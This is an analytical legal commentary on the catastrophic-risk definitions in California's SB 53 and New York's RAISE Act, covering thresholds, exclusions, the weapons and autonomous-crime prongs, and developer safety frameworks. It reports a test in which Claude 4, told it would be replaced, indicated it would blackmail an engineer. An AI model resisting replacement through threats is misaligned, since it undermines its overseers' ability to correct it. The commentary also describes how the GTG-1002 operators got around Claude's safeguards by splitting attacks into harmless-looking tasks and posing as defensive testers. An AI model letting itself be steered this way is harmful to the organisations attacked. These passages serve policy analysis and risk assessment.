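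SB 53's July draft expressly covered rights in money, but the enacted wording doesn't. It would still be hard to argue that stolen money isn't lost property, because theft is one of the crimes in the autonomous conduct prong. It is less clear that lost sales count, because the income a company expected to earn from a factory that now stands idle isn't obviously property it already had.

In both states, loss in the value of equity doesn't count. The ransomware attack in the table therefore falls $300 million short of $1 billion, even though the victim and its shareholders are $1.6 billion worse off. The theft of shares is different because the owner loses the shares themselves. The exclusion covers only equity, so it doesn't expressly rule out a fall in the price of bonds or cryptocurrency. But a developer could argue that a lower market price isn't damage to property.

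The two thresholds are alternatives and can't be combined under either act. An incident that causes 40 serious injuries and $800 million in damage therefore meets neither threshold, although most people would call it a catastrophe.

### The single-incident problem

Suppose a model runs a fraud that takes $60,000 from each of 20,000 people. The losses total $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold, but they may not count as a single incident.

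One could argue that it is, because the fraud has one operator, one method and one purpose, and the victims would probably see themselves as victims of the same fraud. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

In the developer's favor, each victim fell for a separate deception and suffered a separate loss. Legislators also cut the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53. Those words would easily have covered this fraud, so a court may well infer that legislators meant to exclude harms like it.

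Whether the losses came from a single incident probably depends on how the model caused them. If it approached victims one at a time over a year, the developer would have the better argument that the incidents were separate. If it broke into one bank and emptied all 20,000 accounts in a night, the losses would look much more like a single incident.

The harm can build up slowly. If someone releases a pathogen at an airport and 5,000 people die over six months, all the deaths arise from one release. But if 20 people in different countries each use the same model to plan a separate poisoning that kills 10 people, the model has contributed to 200 deaths, and no single poisoning comes close to the threshold.

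The release of the model is probably not the single incident that connects the poisonings. Under the definition, the developer's deployment contributes to the harm, and the incident is a later event in which the model does one of the three listed things.

A developer assessing a new model doesn't have to resolve all this. It can't know whether a criminal would attack in one night or over a year, so if a one-night attack is plausible, the risk may qualify as catastrophic even though a slower version of the same crime wouldn't.

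### The three exclusions

The exclusions remove only the risks they describe, so a model can benefit from an exclusion for one risk and still pose another.

**Publicly accessible information.** A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information in a model's output that the public can already get, in "a substantially similar form", from somewhere other than a foundation model. For example, the exclusion applies if a model repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook available in any public library.

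The exclusion for publicly available information probably doesn't apply when a model combines facts from 40 specialist papers into a plan that a beginner could follow, because the plan wasn't available in a similar form even though the facts were public. The September committee analysis relies on much the same distinction when it compares models with search engines. Tests for weapons risks depend heavily on it.

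The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't protect a model that carries out an attack itself, even if it uses a published method. A developer also can't rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer, because the other source can't be a foundation model. Otherwise, each company could excuse its own model by pointing to everyone else's.

It is unclear whether information counts as publicly accessible if it appears only in expensive journals, private forums or leaked documents, which some of the public can access but not all. It is also unclear whether a web page written by a foundation model counts as a source other than a foundation model. Information can also become public after a model's release or disappear from the web, so a developer that relies on this exclusion should record its source and the date it checked.

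The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity. If the US military lawfully uses a model in an operation that kills 60 people, the risk of those deaths is outside the definition. The exclusion doesn't cover state or foreign governments, or unlawful federal activity. It is less clear whether it covers a private contractor working for a federal agency. Selling a model to the government doesn't exempt the model altogether, because if criminals stole the government's copy and used it in an attack, that attack would not be federal activity.

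The exclusion for other software covers harm caused by a model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". It seems to add little, since the main definition already requires the developer's activity to contribute materially. Its main use is probably to clarify that harm caused by a larger system doesn't count just because the model is part of that system.

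For example, suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patient notes, and a separate dosing program overdoses 60 patients because of its own bug. The model was part of the hospital's software but didn't contribute to the overdoses. The exclusion would not apply if the model had sent the program the wrong doses. It also would not apply if a model attacked a power grid using ordinary hacking tools, because the model chose and directed the tools.

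### Is the bar too high?

Much of the argument about the threshold has been over related bills. In August 2024, eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom criticising SB 1047 for focusing on hypothetical mass casualties instead of more immediate problems such as misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. The same criticism applies to SB 53 and RAISE, which also leave out those harms.

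Shaw Local describes the Illinois bill as functionally the same as the California and New York laws, except that it requires third-party audits. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called many of the bill's requirements modest relative to the scale of the technology. He said that transparency, testing and auditing should be "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability". His argument supports adding other duties, but not necessarily lowering the threshold.

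*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for a stronger law but doesn't object to the threshold figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It criticises SB 53 for lacking verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. It also points out that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already on the market without having any duty under the act to reduce it.

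A stronger objection is that the acts do not add up harms from separate incidents. A model that stole $50 million in a separate fraud every week would take $2.6 billion in a year. If no single fraud could plausibly grow to $1 billion, the model would not pose a catastrophic risk under either act, and the developer's framework would not have to mention the frauds.

Some of the regulated companies defend the approach. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, and Shaw Local reports that the company favoured a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst potential harms. Anthropic backed SB 53 in a letter, praising its focus on large companies building the most powerful systems. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, has called it transparency-focused but still pro-innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order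 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Some of these arguments are better reasons to limit which developers the law covers than to limit which harms it covers. One aim stated in SB 53's findings is to avoid burdening smaller companies, but the computing and revenue thresholds already largely achieve that. Lowering the casualty figure to 10 would put no new framework duties on a start-up with $5 million in revenue.

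A better defence is that the high bar keeps these duties away from ordinary uses. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Without a high bar, a framework might have to cover every bad medical answer and every small scam, and readers could overlook its sections on pathogens and loss of control. Other laws also still cover smaller harms, and RAISE expressly preserves the duties and remedies under those laws.

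The threshold should also depend on what happens when a risk meets it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a federal bill, proposed by Anthropic, that uses the same figures and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model's release. It makes sense to reserve that power for extreme risks. SB 53 and RAISE impose much less drastic duties, so the case for such a high threshold is weaker.

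The catastrophic risk threshold is also in tension with one of SB 53's purposes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Smaller harms are often the earliest evidence of larger ones, and a developer that looks only for catastrophic harms may not collect that evidence.

Lowering the thresholds would solve only part of the problem. A threshold of 10 people or $100 million would still exclude the weekly $50 million frauds. To include them, legislators would have to change the single-incident rule, for example by restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

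## Expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

The weapons prong in both *California SB 53* (2025) and section 1420 of New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, covers a frontier model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" any of four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (together, CBRN). Neither act defines any of these terms, and no court has yet interpreted them.

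### Reading the prong phrase by phrase

"Providing" refers to the help the model gives, regardless of what the recipient manages to do with it, and the prong doesn't mention the recipient's motive. The recipient's ability and motive still matter to the wider definition, because a model that helps only people who can't or won't build a weapon doesn't create a material risk of mass harm.

The weapons prong applies even when the model doesn't act autonomously. Suppose a chemist plans an attack, does all the laboratory work herself and asks a model questions along the way. The weapons prong covers this if the answers amount to expert-level help, but the autonomous conduct prong doesn't, because a human directs the model throughout. Legislators cut assistance with cyberattacks from SB 53, so weapons are now the only field in which a model that only advises a criminal can pose a catastrophic risk.

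This prong is harder to apply to a model that acts without a human. One of OpenAI's thresholds describes a model that uses laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat without human intervention. Such a model is still assisting anyone who asked it for the weapon. If nobody asked, it is hard to say whom the model is assisting, and an assessor should also check the prongs on autonomous conduct and evading control.

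"Creation or release" covers help with either stage. On a literal reading, it doesn't cover helping someone buy or steal a finished weapon, though a court might treat that as help with the release that follows. "Release" fits a pathogen or a gas better than a nuclear bomb. New York's original act used "creation or use", which fits all four weapon types.

The four weapon types are joined by "or," so a model can pose a catastrophic risk through biology alone, and a reassuring result in biology doesn't rule out risk from the other three. The prong doesn't cover expert-level help with a conventional bomb, even one that could kill 200 people. It is less clear whether an ordinary industrial chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill, because the acts don't specify whether the substance or the purpose makes something a weapon.

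### Two readings of "expert-level"

"Expert-level" assistance could mean help as good as a human expert's, or help that lets someone without training perform like an expert. The two readings overlap a good deal, but some models would meet only one of them.

| Illustration | Quality reading | Novice reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers hard laboratory questions as well as a specialist, but beginners who use it still fail | Caught | Not caught |
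| A model saves a trained scientist months of work on a known weapon, but beginners can't follow its answers | Caught | Not caught |
| A model explains things no better than a good student would, but so patiently that beginners succeed | Probably not caught | Caught |

The grammar favours the quality reading. "Expert-level" modifies "assistance", and nothing in the prong mentions novices.

The background supports the novice reading. The governor's working group had warned of CBRN risks from novices, and the Assembly committee justified the prongs as covering what once required expert-level knowledge. SB 53's findings also describe developers' existing safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and OpenAI's framework at the time based its lower weapons threshold on what novices could do.

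The quality reading is probably the better one, since background material can help to interpret the text but can't add a condition to it. The recipient still matters, because the causation test requires a plausible path from the model's help to an actual attack. Until a court decides, it is safer for developers to test both the quality of a model's answers and how much it helps novices. Testing only with novices could miss a model that is dangerous when used by trained people, while testing only answer quality could miss one that is unusually good at teaching.

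Neither reading specifies what level of expert the model should be compared to. In ordinary usage, an expert would be a competent specialist in the relevant field. Some developers' higher thresholds refer to the rarest or world-leading talent, but the statutory wording does not require the model to be that good.

It is also unclear what the model must be expert at. A model's expert-level tax advice might help a weapons group, but it would be odd to call that assistance "in the creation" of a weapon. Expert advice on finding a supplier comes closer to qualifying.

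### Comparing the model with what people can already find

The exclusion for publicly accessible information implies that a model should be compared with what a person could do using a search engine and a library, but no foundation model. A developer therefore shouldn't use its previous release as the baseline, because small increases in help could add up over several releases without any one model appearing to add much.

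OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses a similar baseline. Its lower threshold for biology and chemistry compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. If a journal published a method in 2024, the statute's exclusion would treat it as public, but a person with 2021 tools wouldn't have had it. OpenAI's baseline will therefore sometimes count help that the statute would ignore, erring on the side of caution.

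Most disputes will probably be about whether a model's output is "substantially similar" in form to public sources. A synthesis of public facts, like the plan drawn from 40 specialist papers, probably isn't substantially similar to any of its sources. The argument that it differs is stronger if the model also leaves out the sources' errors and adapts the rest to the user's equipment.

Troubleshooting is even further removed from published sources. If a user describes a failed experiment and the model identifies the cause, the answer depends on details of that user's work, so nobody can have published it. General advice on common mistakes is different because it is widely available in manuals and forums.

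OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with SB 53, draws a comparable line. Its lowest tier includes troubleshooting of common failures. The next tier includes accurate troubleshooting and information that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. The tests differ because publicly accessible information can be hard to find. The lowest tier also includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which may have no close public equivalent if the model assembled it. A developer therefore can't assume that everything in that tier would qualify for the exclusion.

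### Developers' thresholds as they stand

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a lower threshold for helping people with little training and a higher one mainly for new kinds of weapons.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (Tier 2) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical (Tier 3) | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
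| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and deploying, known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Teams that lack rare specialist talent | Developing new chemical or biological weapons |

The *Preparedness Framework* has levels called High and Critical, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its Tiers 2 and 3 in almost the same words. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before deployment. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

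OpenAI wrote this wording for larger disasters than the statutes require. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, whereas the statutory figure is more than 50 people. The High threshold contains no casualty figure, so it can also be applied to the statutory risk, but an assessor should check whether the tests behind it cover a chemical attack that might kill 60 people.

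Tier 2 comes closest to the statutory phrase. One of its examples is giving a non-specialist information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". This example combines the quality and novice readings, so a model that reaches Tier 2 would fall within the prong on either. A model could also fall within the prong without reaching Tier 2, because OpenAI puts help that "lowers barriers to experts" in Tier 1, and some of that help may already be expert-level on the quality reading.

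OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after concluding that a forthcoming model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability.

Anthropic's thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. *CB Threat Models*, a web page that summarises them, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Because of the "and", a model that helps with creation but not deployment might not meet the CB-1 threshold, while the statute requires only one of the two. However, CB-1 also includes obtaining a weapon, which the statute doesn't mention.

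Anthropic (2026) revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly speed up an expert team without being able to replace its best member.

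A model that gives a trained team expert-level help with a known weapon doesn't clearly meet either company's lower threshold, which concerns people with basic backgrounds, or its higher threshold, which mostly concerns new weapons. The statute doesn't distinguish between users by background or between known and new weapons.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compiled the list when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. Anthropic has since updated its policy, and other companies may have too. The companies don't share a common scale, so a label such as "High" can't be compared across policies. To match a company's threshold to the prong, an assessor should find out whom the company assumes the model is helping, what it compares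 that help with, how many casualties it assumes, and which of the four weapon types the threshold covers.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Coverage of nuclear and radiological threats is thinner than coverage of chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked all four together. The 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research categories, for risks that OpenAI doesn't yet consider ready for full tracking. For these threats, it describes the capability that would cause concern and a possible response, heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it sets no High or Critical level.

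The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't fill the gap, because its CBRN tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and materials that are very hard to get, and that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. This is reasonable for nuclear weapons, but OpenAI gives no reason for leaving out radiological weapons, which the statute lists separately.

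Anthropic's coverage is also split between documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once had CBRN thresholds, including one from March 2025 on help to moderately resourced state programmes, but the current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic publishes for SB 53, also covers radiological and nuclear threats, and the company says it uses a tiered system to evaluate models against the risks in the framework. The framework is therefore the better starting point for checking Anthropic's coverage of the weapons prong, since the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy alone would wrongly suggest that radiological and nuclear weapons are left out.

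### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers' evidence comes mainly from sets of expert questions, red-teaming by specialists, and trials of how much a model helps people. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes all three.

Question sets are the cheapest tests and the easiest to repeat. They measure whether a model knows what an expert knows, so they are relevant to the quality reading. But experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner wouldn't know to ask them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that such tests also leave out hands-on skill and the work of keeping a long procedure going for weeks.

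Low scores are more informative than high ones, provided the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't give expert-level help, but one that can might still be of little use in a laboratory. OpenAI likewise says in its framework that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

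In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how good that help was. They can ask follow-up questions, notice subtle errors and test a whole plan instead of isolated facts. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are and how long they spend, and they may extract more from the model than a novice could.

An uplift trial, which compares how people perform with and without the model, is the most direct test of the novice reading and the only one of the three that measures what people do. Many trials stop at written plans, though, and a good plan doesn't prove that its author could carry it out. Laboratory trials come closer to testing that ability, but they are slow and expensive, and companies have usually released newer models by the time the results are out.

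In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group took a broad view of what counts as evidence and didn't expect certainty from any one method. It noted that medicine often gives priority to randomised trials, but argued that the science of AI is too immature for that.

### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

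The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results, so that group had almost exactly the baseline that the statutory exclusion implies. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous exchanges. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

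The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without the models (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

This result does not rule out that the models helped. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

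Other results leaned towards a modest benefit:

- People with the models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance.
- They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- Across 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them got through.

The researchers then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (well over a doubling). The estimated probability that the effect was positive was 85.5%, so some benefit is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate applies to success on single tasks, not to the chance of making a weapon.

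Participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong answers in a task that required exact genetic sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, the only task in which enough people succeeded to test for a link.

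The trial is good evidence against the strong claim that mid-2025 models let novices perform like experts, since about 95% of participants with access to the models didn't complete the core tasks in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence if "expert-level" describes the quality of the assistance, because a trained scientist might have caught the models' errors and used the rest.

Unlike people making a real attempt, participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make success harder. But they worked alone, in four-hour sessions, after four hours of training in how to use the models, and a determined group could have more people, time and training. The researchers caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two named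 funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but, according to the paper, no authority over the design.

The results also highlight a weakness in the developers' thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a future trial found that a model raised the success rate from 6.6% to 9%, OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" wouldn't settle whether the model had reached High. The laws don't quantify "expert-level assistance" either.

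### Anthropic's 2026 findings

Anthropic judges that its more recent models have gone further. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, was published on 1 September. It concludes that the model has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2. Fable blocks certain biology tasks and is on general release, while vetted users can get Mythos with looser restrictions.

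This is consistent with the laboratory trial, whose newest model came out in August 2025, a year before the system card. The trial also measured completed laboratory work, whereas CB-1 concerns whether a model could help significantly, which developers judge from several kinds of evidence. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, so it is unknown how much more the novices would have achieved with a newer model.

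Developers also tend to act before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. It did so because of better results on weapons-related tests and striking reports from outside red-teamers. OpenAI also sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. A company's announcement that a model has reached a threshold may therefore mean only that the company could no longer rule it out.

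A CB-1 finding doesn't automatically mean the weapons prong applies. "Meaningful" help might be less than expert-level, and the statute separately requires a foreseeable and material risk to more than 50 people. Still, CB-1 is about weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and a company that had found its model capable of helping beginners make them would struggle to argue that it had no catastrophic risk to manage. *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic found an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, able to save "even experts substantial time", which is strong evidence under the quality reading too.

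A model that falls short of the CB-2 threshold could still fall under the prong, because CB-2 is about replacing rare talent to develop new weapons, while the statute covers known weapons and help at the level of an ordinary expert.

The finding is also hard for outsiders to check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The conclusion rests mostly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The review also estimates that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with a larger computing budget.

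Its most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although it had given third parties a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. The review proposes that Anthropic at least let an outside assessor see the unpublished data and publish conclusions about it. Outside assessment matters more for weapons than for most other risks because much of the evidence is too dangerous to publish in full.

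## Cyberattacks and named crimes committed without meaningful human oversight

The autonomous conduct prong requires a model to act, whereas giving advice can be enough under the weapons prong. Both AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* require conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

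### The autonomy condition applies to cyberattacks too

The condition about human oversight comes before the word "either" and describes the conduct itself, so it applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. A large cyberattack therefore doesn't count merely because AI assisted in it. The drafting history supports this reading, since legislators removed the July wording about assisting in a cyberattack. If a criminal asks a model to write malware and then plants it himself, the attack is outside the prong, even if it causes a citywide blackout.

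The prong covers conduct only when meaningful human oversight, intervention, and supervision are all absent. In ordinary usage, overseeing a model means watching what it does, intervening means changing its course, and supervising means directing its work.

The human overseeing the model doesn't have to be trying to prevent harm. A gang leader who carefully manages a model's attack on a hospital network is supervising it, so the better he manages it, the weaker the case that the prong covers the attack. A court could avoid this odd result by reading "oversight" as a check on the model's behaviour, as people in AI policy tend to use the word, but it would have to stretch the text because "intervention" and "supervision" don't imply a check.

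If routine log reviews by a developer's safety team counted as oversight, hardly anything a model did on the developer's servers would fall under this prong. The requirement that oversight be "meaningful" probably excludes reviews that gave the team no realistic chance of stopping an attack in time.

Neither act defines "cyberattack". It presumably means breaking into, disrupting or damaging a computer system without permission, so a security test the system's owner has agreed to wouldn't count, at least until the model goes beyond the agreed targets. Stealing data without damaging anything probably does count. A cyberattack also doesn't have to be one of the four named crimes, though the law firm DWT's convenient label for the prong, "autonomous criminal activity", could suggest that it does. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)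 notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. If anyone defines the word by rule, it will probably be that department.

### How much involvement is meaningful?

Almost every model starts work because a human told it to. If that first instruction counted as meaningful intervention, the prong would cover only attacks that a model launched on its own initiative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't seem to have read it that narrowly. In its September analysis, the committee explains the prongs partly by frontier models' ability to operate with "minimal or no human prompting", which allows for some prompting.

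Beyond that, the outcome probably depends on what the human decided, and whether they knew enough and had enough time to decide differently.

| What the human does | Within the prong? |
|---|---|
| Gets malware from the model and carries out the attack himself | No |
| Approves each break-in and each theft of data before the model goes ahead | Probably not |
| Names one company, starts the model and comes back a week later | Unclear |
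| Has a stop button and a live log, but the log moves too fast to follow | Unclear, but there is a good argument for yes |
| Tells the model to raise money, and the model decides to hack a bank | Yes |

### Testing the word on GTG-1002

An espionage campaign shows how hard this prong is to apply. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored, used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

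The operators built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. The software tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests.

| Stage | What humans decided | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Whom to target | Very little |
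| Reconnaissance | Almost nothing once it began | Mapped networks, catalogued hundreds of services and looked for weaknesses |
| Break-in | Whether to go ahead, after reviewing the model's findings | Wrote and tested the attack code, then used it |
| Stolen credentials | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems | Collected them and worked out what each one opened |
| Data theft | What to take and keep | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value |

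Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, and human review took five to twenty minutes. Human time was at most about 14% of the total in either example, based on the longest human time and the shortest model time.

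**The case for coverage.** A few minutes of review can't amount to meaningful supervision of several hours' work, especially when the reviewer is reading the model's own summary and recommendations. At its peak the operation made multiple requests per second, too many for anyone to follow. The software that moved the attack between phases can't count as human supervision either. "Conduct" also needn't mean the whole campaign, so parts of the attack could be judged separately. The reconnaissance had almost no human guidance, and the same is true of much of the work between approvals. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally, which supports coverage.

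**The case against** is that humans made the decisions that matter most: whom to attack, whether to break in and what to steal. "Meaningful" describes the quality of their involvement, not how long it took. They could have stopped any break-in by withholding approval. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes human operators using Claude agents to automate their operations, which sounds like people using a tool. Legislators in both states also dropped the phrase "limited human intervention", which would have fitted this campaign well.

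Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether there was meaningful human oversight. The company refers to "minimal human oversight" in one place and to humans in "strategic supervisory roles" in another.

The case against coverage is probably stronger, even if the campaign is divided into parts, because the harm comes mainly from the break-ins and thefts, which humans approved. The campaign wouldn't have met the size threshold anyway, as nothing in Anthropic's account suggests losses near $1 billion.

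This should still give developers little comfort. The definition is about risk, so an assessor has to consider what the model could do without the approvals. GTG-1002's operators chose to include those approval steps, and a more reckless group could leave them out. The remaining barrier would be the model's unreliability, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle may shrink with each new model, so a conclusion based on it needs regular retesting.

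### The four crimes in California and New York

Neither act specifies which jurisdiction's criminal law determines whether the conduct "would constitute" a crime, and New York's current text no longer refers to the state's penal law. A court would probably start with its own state's criminal law, and the two states define the four crimes differently.

| Crime | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
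| Murder | Unlawful killing with malice, which includes conscious disregard for life | Killing with intent to cause death, or recklessly with depraved indifference to life |
| Assault | Attempt to injure, with the present ability to do so; no injury needed | Actual injury needed; recklessness can be enough |
| Extortion | Obtaining property, anything else of value or an official act through force or fear | A form of larceny; covers obtaining property through fear |
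| Theft | One offence covering stealing, embezzlement and fraud | Larceny, which covers the same ground and extortion |

**Murder** is the closest match. The New York State Senate's *Murder in the second degree* defines the offence mainly as killing with intent to cause death, but also includes reckless killings that show a depraved indifference to human life. California's definition of malice includes comparable cases. Most deliberate mass killings would be murder in either state.

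**Assault** differs more. California defines it as an attempt to commit a violent injury by someone with the present ability to do so, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. In the California Supreme Court's *People v. Williams* (2001), a man fired a shotgun at a truck while his rival crouched nearby. The court held that an attacker must act intentionally and actually know the facts that make physical force against someone the probable and direct result. The attacker doesn't have to want to hurt anyone or even recognise the risk, but recklessness or criminal negligence alone isn't enough.

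Assault in New York requires an actual injury, but under the New York State Senate's *Assault in the third degree* (2014), causing one recklessly is enough, as is causing one through criminal negligence with a deadly weapon or dangerous instrument. More serious degrees cover, for example, intentionally causing serious injury, as in the New York State Senate's *Assault in the second degree*. The prong refers to "the crime of" assault without naming a degree, so the least serious degree, a misdemeanour, may be enough.

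These differences could change the result. Imagine a model that runs a fleet of driverless vans and sends them down a street full of people to meet a deadline, seriously injuring 60:

- If the model had processed camera images of the crowd, its conduct might be assault in both states. It had the relevant facts (California) and apparently ignored an obvious risk (New York).
- If the model never checked the cameras, it only should have known about the crowd. That isn't assault in California. In New York it could be, through criminal negligence with a dangerous instrument, which a van can be.
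- If the vans miss everyone but cause an explosion that destroys $1.2 billion of property, New York's offence isn't complete because nobody was hurt. California's might be, if the model knew it was driving at people.

**Extortion** in California covers wrongfully using force or fear to obtain property "or other consideration", or an official act from a public officer (Public.Law, *Penal Code section 518*). In New York, extortion is a way of stealing property by making someone fear an injury, a criminal accusation, the exposure of a secret or one of several other harms (New York State Senate, *Larceny; defined*).

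If a model threatens to expose a public official's secret unless he opens a dam, and the flood destroys $2 billion of property, the threat looks like extortion in California. It probably isn't extortion in New York, because the official handed over no property. New York has a separate crime of coercion for threats like this one, but the prong doesn't list it.

Models have already made threats in tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. California defines "consideration" as anything of value, and staying in service arguably has value to the model. It is hard to see how staying in service could be property under New York's definition. The experiment fell far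 below the size threshold, but it shows that the difference between the two laws could matter in practice.

**Theft** covers mostly the same conduct in both states, under different names. California's definition, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), combines stealing, embezzlement and fraud into one offence. New York calls the general offence larceny and includes false pretences, false promises, wage theft and deed theft (obtaining property through forged or fraudulent title documents). A payroll agent that underpaid a million workers might therefore be committing larceny. The drafters of the AI safety laws probably did not have such a case in mind, and the single-incident rule would make it hard to bring within the definition of catastrophic risk.

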